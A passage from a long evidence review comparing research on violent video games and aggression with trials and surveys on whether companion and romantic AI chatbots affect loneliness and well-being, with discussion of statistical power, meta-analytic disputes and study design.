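d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

The trial had 981 participants, so each of the three modes had about 327 people, as did each of the three conversation types. With groups of that size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.22. The disputed effect of violent games, r = 0.08, is equivalent to a d of about 0.16. If the engaging voice had changed loneliness by that much compared with text, the trial would have had only about a 53% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 610 people per mode, or more than 1,800 in all.

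Adjusting for each person's starting score makes smaller effects detectable. If loneliness at the start correlated at 0.7 with loneliness at the end, which is plausible over a month, the smallest detectable d would fall from 0.22 to 0.16. A strict correction for testing four outcomes would raise it to about 0.19. For a comparison between two of the nine small groups, such as personal chats by text and personal chats with the engaging voice, the smallest detectable d is about 0.38 before any adjustment.

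The more basic limitation, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed, is that all nine groups used a chatbot. If every version had made people lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount, the trial would have found no difference between the groups. It compares ways of using a chatbot and can't show whether using one is good for people.

### A warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested companionship more directly by varying how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it sought a relationship with the user. They identified a direction corresponding to this behaviour in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a model with publicly available weights. Adding this "steering vector" made the model warm, humorous and willing to talk about its supposed feelings, while subtracting it made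 the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to one of five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over time. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth (+0.5) produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of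 about +0.3.

This is the clearest experimental support for the dependence half of the displacement theory, because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour. But the effects are modest, and the one behavioural test was less conclusive. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so overall, partly because users of the coldest version did so surprisingly often.

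Kirk and colleagues also describe a "dependency" pattern, in which a person's sadness at parting from the chatbot rises over the month while their liking for it falls. It appeared in 23% of participants. Sadness rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two were unrelated, which is more than the share who did. The difference between randomly assigned groups is more persuasive. The researchers estimate that one extra person would show the pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political ones with a cold version.

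This attachment came with no measurable change in emotional or social health over four weeks. Emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general well-being, was the same with the warm and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). For social health, which combined loneliness with social connectedness, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude a difference of 0.16, so this null result is much more informative than the one from Fang's trial.

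People who discussed emotional matters with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off and those who discussed politics were better off. This points more to a missed benefit than to harm, but the researchers hadn't randomised the comparison with people who talked only once.

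### Adding conversations and taking the chatbot away

Researchers have to assign chatbot use to find out whether the use itself makes people lonelier. Two trials published in 2026 did this in opposite ways, and both measured participants' contact with other people.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The control group carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article. Those who had the conversations enjoyed them, but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

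The economists committed in advance to measures that could show either better or worse social lives, including meals eaten alone and meetings with friends or relatives. Their plan set out the case for both outcomes. The trial is therefore a fair test, and its result favours displacement over relief.

The harm could still be small. The team planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With the even split used earlier for games, an effect of that size would put 51.5 of every 100 people who had the conversations in the lonelier half, compared with 50 if there were no effect. In a trial this large, a statistically significant result establishes the direction of an effect but is only weak evidence that the effect matters.

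The cause is also uncertain. The control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of spending part of each day dwelling on one's problems. Fréget suggested to Fortune that the conversations might prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out. Emotional topics had a small disadvantage in Kirk's trial, which fits this explanation. A second control group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would help identify the cause.

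Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead tested the effect of taking chatbots away. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, paid them to give up AI assistants and blocked more than thirty such services on their computers. A randomly chosen half lost access for two weeks. The other half, the control group, lost it for one day so that everyone experienced losing access.

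People who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and had more in-person interactions, by 0.18. They also felt better supported, but their emotional state and broader psychological well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, though only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. It's a little odd that the difference lasted, because usage records from a subset of participants showed no significant difference in AI use between the groups by then. Those who quit may have revived some friendships, or they may have wanted to report that their effort had done them good.

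Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected. Some participants said that they had started asking friends, family or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Chatbots can apparently displace human contact even when people use them for practical questions. If so, displacement is not specific to companionship or romance.

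In Zhao's data, the effect of stopping chatbot use did not depend on self-reported daily time. If chatbot use caused loneliness in proportion to the time spent, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, so this result makes it more likely that the heavy users in Fang's trial were worse off at least partly for other reasons. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more from stopping, which could mean that slow changes in routine matter more than minutes per day.

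### How the evidence compares with the game experiments

The experiments on games assigned people a violent game, but none of the companion trials assigned romance. De Freitas and Li gave people caring or supportive conversation, Guingrich and Graziano asked for daily chats with a companion, and the students on Replika followed a plan built around psychological support and study help. Fang's team assigned personal topics to some participants. Kirk's warm versions were designed to be relationship-seeking, but the researchers defined this as friendliness and self-disclosure, not courtship. Participants in the French trial chose their own personal topics, so a few may have flirted, but nobody asked them to. Zhao's team only took chatbots away. These trials therefore provide no direct evidence about romance, and applying their results to it means assuming that a chatbot lover affects people roughly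 as a chatbot friend does.

The companion trials lasted weeks, compared with the minutes typical of game experiments, but their advantage is smaller in total hours. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes, as in Kirk's trial, add up to between about 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, whereas the German volunteers who played Grand Theft Auto averaged 35 hours over eight weeks. Neither literature has tested anything close to spending every evening with a companion for a year.

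The companion trials measure more natural outcomes, such as dinners eaten alone, than the violence studies, which use stand-ins for aggression such as the dose of hot sauce given to a stranger. But almost all the companion results are self-reports from people who knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Choosing a noise blast, another measure used in the violence studies, is a behaviour rather than a self-report, and its purpose is harder for participants to guess.

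Preregistration is also much more common in companion chatbot research than in game research. The French, British, Canadian and Stanford teams all preregistered, as did Guingrich and Graziano, and journals and working-paper series contain plenty of null results. The companion literature has therefore probably avoided the worst of the selective publishing that inflated the game results. This is hard to check with so few trials, because a funnel plot needs dozens.

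Control groups are the weaker part of this research. Most game experiments compare a violent game with a non-violent one, so their results can be pooled, but companion chatbot trials have used many different control conditions, as the table shows. The last column uses the formula above, assuming equal groups and no adjustment for starting scores.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Smallest d reliably detectable |
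|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 2 weeks | Texting a peer, or a journal | 0.40 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | 0.41 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other modes or topics | 0.22 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | 0.14 |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | 0.06 (planned) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | One day without AI | 0.22 |

The smaller trials could easily have missed harms or benefits as small as those disputed in research on video games, so their null results don't contradict the French finding. The French trial suggests that adding personal conversations with an AI makes adults slightly lonelier over a month, while De Freitas's experiments show that a chat temporarily relieves loneliness. Like the long Grand Theft Auto trial, the companion trials recruited adults and university students, so they don't show how a companion affects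 a fourteen-year-old.

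## Violent games over years and across populations

Follow-up studies can test Hilgard's idea that a year of play could change a child more than 15 minutes could. The researchers don't choose what the children play, so they have to separate the effect of the games from what each child was already like.

### Adjusting for earlier aggression

Most follow-up studies use a regression, which in its simplest form predicts later aggression from two earlier measurements:

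later aggression = a × earlier aggression + b × violent play + error

The coefficient b shows whether, among children who started out equally aggressive, those who played more violent games ended up more aggressive. If every variable is in standard deviations, then

b = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / (1 − r₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation of violent play with later aggression, r₂ its correlation with earlier aggression, and r₃ the correlation between earlier and later aggression. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both 0.20 and r₃ is 0.60. Then b is 0.08 / 0.96, or about 0.08. More than half of the original correlation has gone, because it came from children who were already aggressive when the study began. Meta-analysts in this field usually treat b as an effect size on the same scale as r.

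Adjusting for earlier aggression can remove too little of its influence, because questionnaires measure aggression imperfectly and two children with the same score may not be equally aggressive. Suppose that games have no effect, that a fifth of the variation in aggression scores is noise, and that true aggression correlates at 0.24 with violent play and at 0.8 with itself a year later. The regression would still give a b of about 0.04 for violent play.

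Adjusting for other factors can also make the effect of violent games look too small. If the games lead a boy to friends who fight, and those friends make him more aggressive, adjusting for his friends removes part of the games' effect. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), a commentary on an earlier meta-analysis by Ferguson, argues that Ferguson's choice of adjusted effect sizes was unjustified.

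### Two meta-analyses of mostly the same studies

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants. Hull told Scientific American that he kept reading criticisms of the literature that he thought were untrue, and the team designed the meta-analysis to check them. The association between violent game play and later physical aggression was about 0.11 after adjustment for earlier aggression, and about 0.08, the effect size discussed earlier, after adjustment for every available covariate. Dartmouth's press release, *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018), described the researchers who still disputed such a link as "a vocal minority".

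Three of those researchers, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, published their own meta-analysis in 2020, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*. They took most of their studies from Prescott's list and added some that were newer or that they thought Prescott's team had missed. The 28 samples included about 21,000 young people, and the overall effect size was 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). They concluded that the studies do not support a substantive long-term link.

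Prescott's more exact figure, 0.078, lies inside that interval, so the two estimates are compatible. The teams disagreed mainly about how to interpret such a number. Prescott's team treated a small but statistically significant association as evidence of a real effect. Drummond and colleagues had preregistered that they would count any result below 0.10 as not supporting the hypothesis. They acknowledge that this threshold is debatable, and report that one peer reviewer wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.04, the 0.059 estimate would have counted in favour of the hypothesis.

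They also say that the variance explained is about 43% lower in their estimate than in Prescott's. That is correct for the squared effect sizes, but the effect size itself fell by only 24%, and Funder and Ozer's objection to squaring applies here too.

Drummond's team makes a better argument when it compares study designs. The team gave each study one point for each of six practices it followed, such as using a standardised measure of aggression, taking violence ratings from someone other than the player, and preregistering the analysis. The ten studies with three or more points had an average effect size of 0.012. The table uses the same even-split conversion as before, in which 50 means no effect.

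| Follow-up studies | Effect size | Violent-game players in the more aggressive half |
|---|---|---|
| Prescott, adjusted for earlier aggression | 0.11 | 55.5 |
| Prescott, all covariates | 0.08 | 54 |
| Drummond, all 28 samples | 0.059 | 53 |
| Drummond, no standardised aggression measure (11) | 0.113 | 55.7 |
| Drummond, standardised aggression measure (17) | 0.026 | 51.3 |
| Drummond, three or more good practices (10) | 0.012 | 50.6 |

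Poor measurement normally weakens a correlation because noise hides the relationship, but here the studies with looser measures found stronger correlations. This suggests that some researchers got stronger results because they could choose how to score their data. A project in Singapore shows how scoring can change between papers. One paper combined three questions into a score for violent play, and a later paper by the same group used four questions, two of them new, and split them into two scores.

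The interval for the ten better studies runs from −0.010 to 0.034, which excludes 0.08. This is the best evidence that the long-term association is negligible, but it comes from an exploratory split. Drummond's team had preregistered the scoring of good practices but not this division of the studies. Only two of the 28 studies were preregistered, and Ferguson had led both. Some of the standardised measures were designed to detect clinical problems, so they may miss a small increase in pushing and shoving.

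Researchers' expectations probably influence results on both sides of the debate. Drummond's team found an average effect size of 0.114 in papers that cited no research contradicting their hypothesis, compared with 0.032 in papers that cited some. Tests found no publication bias, so the follow-up studies don't seem to be distorted by missing null results, as the laboratory literature was.

The two teams also disagreed about whether the effect grows with time, as the General Aggression Model implies it should. Prescott's team found some evidence of growth, but only in an analysis that assumed the true effect was the same in every study. Drummond's team found slightly smaller effects in longer studies and wrote that this contradicts the idea that effects accumulate. But the relationship was −0.046, less than half of the team's own threshold for a meaningful result, and the paper's results section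 more sensibly describes study length as having little impact. In any case, a longer study doesn't necessarily involve more violent play, since a child who played Call of Duty at 11 may have moved on to football games by 13.

The evidence for differences between ethnic groups is equally weak. Prescott's team found the largest effect among white participants, a smaller one among Asian participants and no significant effect among Hispanic participants, but these differences also disappeared when the analysis allowed the true effect to vary from study to study. Most of the studies of Latino teenagers took place in Laredo, Texas, and used well-validated measures of aggression. Drummond's team argues that the measures explain the difference, which is more plausible than violent games having no effect on Latino teenagers in particular.

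Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele tried to settle the wider argument by reanalysing several of the competing meta-analyses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, they found considerable agreement on "consistent, but small, detrimental effects" on aggressive behaviour. Drummond and Sauer (2019) objected in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content* that this wrongly treats the meta-analyses as equally sound. Mathur replied on the annotation site Hypothesis that the reanalysis had never claimed to fix the flaws in the underlying studies, and that a small effect can still matter when millions of people play. Both replies are fair, but the second applies only if the small effect is real, and the flaws in the studies put that in doubt.

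### A survey with the analysis fixed in advance

Preregistration should help here. The best-known preregistered study of teenagers, *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019), was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had any results. However, it surveyed the teenagers only once and did not follow them over time.

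The researchers questioned 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and the same number of their carers. The teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and how long they played each one. A coder who didn't know the purpose of the study looked up whether each game carried the European ratings board's violence label. The carers rated the teenagers' aggressive behaviour. This avoids a common problem in studies where teenagers report both, because those who exaggerate both their gaming and their fighting can create a false correlation.

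Przybylski and Weinstein asked whether violent play has a measurable effect on real-world aggression, and wrote that "the answer is no". In their study of teenagers, time spent on violent games correlated with aggressive behaviour at 0.078 before adjustment. After adjustment for gender and the teenagers' own reports of how aggressive they were, the figure was 0.01, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.10.

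That claim is too strong. The result clearly excludes an effect of about 0.2, the size the researchers had planned the study around. But the interval includes 0.08, so the survey can't settle the dispute between Prescott and Drummond.

The adjustment for aggressive traits is a bigger problem. Follow-up studies adjust for aggression measured before the period in question, but this survey measured the teenagers' aggressive traits at the same time as the outcome. If games had made a boy more aggressive, both he and his mother would have rated him as more aggressive. Adjusting for his own rating would then hide the effect of the games.

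Miles-Novelo (2022), in *Media effects research*, a dissertation whose advisers included Craig Anderson and Douglas Gentile, reanalysed the data and criticised this overcontrol and the measures of aggression and violent play. Miles-Novelo replaced the simple violence label with a more detailed coding of the games and reported that the usual relationship with aggression reappeared. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025), a journal article, makes essentially the same argument with the same data.

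The criticism of the adjustment is right, but it doesn't establish a large effect, because the correlation was 0.078 even with no adjustment. Getting a substantially larger figure requires changing how the study measures violence or aggression, and the critics chose their changes after the original result was public. Choosing measures that late is risky. In the same survey, agreement with the statement "I spend a lot of time playing video games" correlated with aggressive behaviour at 0.25, and Przybylski and Weinstein point out that researchers without a preregistered plan could have made that their main finding.

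### Changes within one person

If boys who play violent games more than their classmates also get into more fights, that is a between-person association. A within-person effect would mean that a boy gets into more fights than usual after six months of playing violent games more than usual. Temperament and family can easily explain the first pattern, but they explain the second less easily because they stay much the same from one half-year to the next.

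Ordinary regressions mix the two together. With at least three rounds of data, researchers can split each score into parts:

score = group average + person's usual difference from it + temporary departure

Some longitudinal studies test whether a temporary increase in a person's violent play predicts a temporary increase in their aggression at the next round of data collection. Comparing each person with themselves removes confounders that stay constant, but not those that change, such as trouble at home.

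Johannes and colleagues used this method with unusually good data on play. Two game companies supplied logs showing exactly how long 2,580 people had played the shooters Apex Legends and Outriders over six weeks. The players filled in three surveys, two weeks apart. Playing an hour a day more than usual was followed by a drop in anger of about 0.01 or 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

The logs avoid the errors in people's memories of how much they play, but the rest of the data is weaker. The outcome was one question from a well-being survey about feeling angry, which doesn't measure violent behavior. The average player was 33. Fewer than 3% of the people invited agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of those who took the first survey also took the third.

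Using their central estimate, the researchers calculated that an average Apex Legends player would need to play another 50 hours a day to change their anger by half a point, which implies a very small effect. At the upper end of the confidence interval, however, an extra 1.6 hours a day would raise anger by half a point, and many people play that much more in some weeks.

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, studied younger players over a longer period. They surveyed 3,010 Czech children and teenagers, aged 11 to 16 at the start, four times at six-month intervals. Participants named up to three of their most-played games, and the researchers scored each game for violence from 0 to 5, using ratings from the review organisation Common Sense Media and from their own trained raters. Each participant was given the score of their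 most violent game.

As expected, participants who generally played more violent games were more physically aggressive (r = 0.24) and verbally aggressive (r = 0.12). But an increase in a participant's violent play didn't significantly predict a later change in that person's physical or verbal aggression, or in either of two kinds of empathy. For physical aggression, the three estimates were −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06. There was some sign that aggression influenced later play, but the pattern was inconsistent. A rise in physical aggression predicted less violent games in one half-year and more violent games in another.

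This is roughly what the catalyst model predicts, that aggressive children choose violent games and the games have little effect on them. But the study isn't precise enough to rule out a small effect. The interval around the last of the three estimates reaches 0.16, and by the guidelines Lacko and colleagues use, anything above 0.12 is large for this kind of model. They also didn't measure playing time, so ten minutes a week of Grand Theft Auto counted the same as four hours a day.

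Other within-person studies have found mixed results. Lacko's team cites two studies, with three rounds each, that found increases in aggression or bullying after increases in violent play. It also cites research that questioned players repeatedly over 27 sessions and found an effect of 0.01 in one sample and no significant effect in the other.

Teng and Bushman (2026) reanalysed the Czech data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* and listed six concerns, including the missing data, the measures and a statistical model with too many parameters. The missing data is a serious concern because only 1,052 of the original 3,010 participants took part in the last round, and the oldest were the most likely to drop out.

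Their reanalysis doesn't support the General Aggression Model much, though. Violent play had a strong positive association with aggression between people, but a negative one within individuals. Taken at face value, people were less aggressive when they played more violent games than usual. An increase in violent play did predict lower cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone else is feeling, as the model would predict. Teng and Bushman also object to drawing causal conclusions from correlational data, but that objection applies at least as strongly to the between-person association.

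Lacko's team replied in a preprint, *Analytical Robustness or Theoretical Preservation?*, that the reanalysis depended on a narrow set of choices. The team reran its own models in several other ways, and the results varied somewhat and did not consistently support the General Aggression Model. It added that a theory cannot be refuted if its defenders can count contradictory findings as support. A later version of the preprint is titled *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*.

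Within-person studies can miss harm that happened before they began, and neither side can fix this by reanalyzing the Czech data. If years of violent entertainment had already made a child more aggressive by age 11, the model would count the increase as part of that child's usual level, not as an effect of the violence. Only a study that starts much earlier could detect it. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* found that boys whose parents reported violent viewing at preschool age described themselves as more physically aggressive 11 years later. That study concerned television, not games, and it compared different children, so differences between their families could explain the result.

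### Crime rates

Follow-up studies mostly measure minor aggression, and serious violence is too rare to learn much about from a sample of a few thousand teenagers. Economists have instead compared sales of violent entertainment with police records for whole populations.

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, found that assaults in the United States fell when audiences for violent films were large, whereas they should have risen if violent films made people violent straight away. The economists used the fact that these audiences rise and fall sharply from one weekend to the next, depending on what the studios release. Assaults fell during the evening because people sitting in a cinema can't be fighting outside a bar, an effect the economists call voluntary incapacitation. Assaults also fell in the hours after midnight, when the films were over, which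 the economists attribute partly to people having drunk less.

In *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016) examined whether sales of violent games affect violent crime. Sales and crime might move together for other reasons, such as school holidays, so they used features of the games, including quality, to isolate changes in sales that those outside factors didn't cause. They found no increase in violent crime when violent games sold well, and possibly a small decrease.

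Such results are compatible with the laboratory finding that violent entertainment makes people slightly more aggressive for a short time. Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 young men who spend Friday night drinking assault someone, that only 4 would do so if they watched an ordinary film instead, and that 6 would if they watched a violent one. A laboratory experiment comparing the two films would find that the violent one increases assaults by 50%. But the police would record 14 fewer assaults for every 100,000 men who watched the violent film instead of drinking.

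Experiments compare playing a violent game with playing another game, while crime data reflect how playing one differs from whatever people would otherwise have done. The same distinction matters for companion chatbots. In the French trial, conversations with an AI seem to have replaced some dinners with other people, whereas an evening of Grand Theft Auto may replace a more harmful activity.

Crime data can't show what happens to individuals. Total crime could fall even if a game made a few people more dangerous, as long as it kept many more people at home. The data also don't show whether the people arrested had watched the film or played the game. And the comparisons cover days or weeks, while a nine-year-old whom violent games slowly made more aggressive might not appear in police records for another decade.

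## Romantic chatbot users in surveys and follow-up studies

None of the companion chatbot trials assigned participants to romantic use, so the evidence about it comes from people who chose it. Researchers have surveyed these users, read their chats and Reddit posts, and, in a few studies, followed up with them months later.

### How many adults have tried a romantic chatbot

Brian Willoughby of Brigham Young University and three colleagues surveyed 2,969 American adults online. Dolan (2025), in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*, reports that the team used quotas to match the US population on age, gender and race, and added more people aged 18 to 29. The survey covered three activities: following social media accounts that post AI-generated pictures of idealised men or women, viewing AI-generated pornography, and chatting with AI designed to simulate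 a romantic partner.

Nearly 19% of survey respondents had chatted with a simulated partner, including more than one in four of those under 30. People who had done so averaged about 50 minutes a week. About a third of these users said the chats were sexually arousing, and roughly 16% had sexual conversations with AI at least weekly, which is no more than 3% of all respondents.

This definition of romantic use is broad enough to include someone who opened a girlfriend app once out of curiosity, but someone who has fallen in love with ChatGPT might answer no, because OpenAI didn't design it to simulate a partner. The extra young adults would also raise the 19% figure unless the team weighted its results. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites another survey, of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, that distinguishes regular use from experimentation. Among those who were dating,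 engaged or married, 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and another 20–30% had at least tried one.

In the Brigham Young survey, people who had chatted with simulated partners or used AI pornography scored slightly higher on depression and slightly lower on life satisfaction, after adjustment for age, gender, social media use and religious attendance. The evidence on loneliness is weaker. Willoughby told PsyPost that the team was finding links with both depression and loneliness, but Dolan lists no loneliness scale, only scales for depression, life satisfaction, relationship satisfaction and attitudes to AI.

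People in committed relationships were more likely than single people to have used romantic chatbots, so lacking a partner probably isn't the main reason for trying one. An unhappy relationship might be the main reason, and it could also explain the depression. The team surveyed everyone only once, so it can't tell these possibilities apart. This study comes closest of the large ones to isolating romance, but its three activities don't include friendship with a chatbot, so it can't show whether romantic users fare worse than people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

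### What Character.AI users come for and what they do

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters other users have created. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the app for more than a month, and 237 of them donated chats containing 464,687 messages. The team, mostly at Stanford, first circulated the study as *The Rise of AI Companions*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026.

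Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. Among participants who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation. Romantic roleplay appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions, but a much smaller share of participants (also 11.8%) called their relationship romantic, so some of the roleplay was probably just fiction.

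People who named companionship as their main use scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than people who used chatbots equally intensively for other reasons. (The paper labels its coefficients as standardised, but intercepts of about 4.6 imply that well-being is in raw points.) Judging by the spread of answers in *Living with AI Companions*, a later study by the same team, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so the gap is a d of about 0.37. For two groups of unequal size,

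r ≈ d × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of people in one of the groups. With p at 0.118, r is about 0.12.

That figure depends heavily on the controls. When the researchers adjusted for how many friends and relatives a person could confide in, instead of intensity of use, the gap shrank to 0.22 points, an r of about 0.05. The gap differs between the models partly because intensive users reported higher well-being, so companionship seekers look worse when compared with equally intensive users. Both models gave almost the same results when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions. The researchers treat an r of 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest, and the association is above that in the first model and below it in the second.

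Stanford's AI institute publicised the study in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), with a summary about lower well-being among users with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. People with few confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they also had lower well-being. But the researchers tested whether companionship use was worse for isolated people and found no sign that it was. The association between companionship use and well-being was about as strong for people with many confidants as for people with few, and the data were 6.55 times as likely under a model with no such difference as under a model with one.

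For heavy use of any kind, the pattern was closer to the opposite of the headline finding. By the study's coefficients, a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use went with 0.36 points more well-being for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, but only 0.14 points more for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues interpret these numbers as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human friendship. One survey isn't enough to decide between these readings.

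People who named companionship as their main use had lower well-being, relative to other users, the more intensively they used chatbots and the more they disclosed to them. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers instead identified companionship use from people's descriptions. Some users may have confided in a chatbot because they were already in trouble. Of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

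The team described how common romance was but didn't test its association with well-being, so all these results are about companionship in general.

### The MIT survey of regular users

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for at least a month. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness (r = 0.10), but frequency of use was not significantly associated with it. After adjustment for personality, social network and other factors, the association with session length fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Its p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.14, which includes both zero and values above the 0.08 disputed in games research.

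The other factors included problematic use, which long sessions may cause, so adjusting for it could hide part of the effect of long sessions. The researchers estimated this indirect effect at 0.018, so the hidden part is probably small. Neuroticism (0.36) and social network size (−0.32) had much stronger associations with loneliness than any chatbot-related factor did.

These results conflict with Stanford's less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues tested how long people used chatbots, and intensive use wasn't associated with lower well-being in the Stanford data either. Lower well-being there was associated with using chatbots for company, and in the MIT survey, too, people who used them for companionship tended to be lonelier.

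The MIT team also used a clustering algorithm to sort participants into seven types. "Fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) and "lonely moderate users" (14%) had similarly high scores for problematic use, but the first group was less lonely than average and the second was very lonely. This could mean that the same habit is harmless for some people and harmful for others, but the types are poorly separated. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better people fit their own type than the nearest other one, averaged −0.04, so the typical participant fitted about as well into a neighbouring type.

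The sample in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* also leaned towards casual use. Nearly a third used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. Romantic and sexual conversations were rare, and the researchers didn't analyse them separately. If romance is rare even among regular users of companion chatbots, most of the 19% in the Brigham Young survey were probably experimenting rather than in a lasting relationship with a chatbot.

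### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examined which comes first, loneliness or turning to AI for companionship. They surveyed 2,149 adults from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months, and 979 people completed every survey.

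*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months, whether for advice on life decisions, regular conversation or companionship. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so. Participants also reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

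| Pattern from one survey to the next | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Lonelier people later used chatbots more | Yes | Yes |
| People who used chatbots more later felt lonelier | Yes | No |

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is fairly consistent, but the evidence that use leads to loneliness is less certain and depends on the measure. In the Association for Psychological Science article *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn called the effect of use on loneliness the "more surprising and important" result. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, so it may have changed too slowly to show a real effect within four months. But answers to a single question are noisy, and the analysis was exploratory, so the effect on isolation could be due to chance.

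The study tested whether events such as break-ups could explain the association, as they might in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Participants who went through a break-up felt less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. Other major life events didn't predict more chatbot use either. These results weaken that explanation, but they don't cover gradual changes such as slowly worsening depression.

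None of this is specifically about romance. The researchers counted someone who asked a chatbot whether to change jobs as a social user, and they didn't analyse romantic users separately.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed people through their Reddit posts, without questioning them. The team, led from Aalto University in Finland, searched a Reddit forum about Replika for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep". It collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. It then estimated how many posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts, using software trained on Reddit forums about those subjects. The software was right about 90% of the time in tests.

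The researchers compared 1,984 Replika users with three groups of other Reddit users: people in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals and not about AI assistants. They matched the groups on how much people posted, the words they used, and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. Then they calculated a difference in differences:

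effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

The table gives the results in percentage points. A value of 0.58 means roughly 0.58 extra posts in every hundred.

| Comparison group | Loneliness | Depression | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forums | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Voice assistant forums | 0.58 | 1.83 | 0.95 |
| No AI forums | 0.44 | 1.67 | 0.61 |

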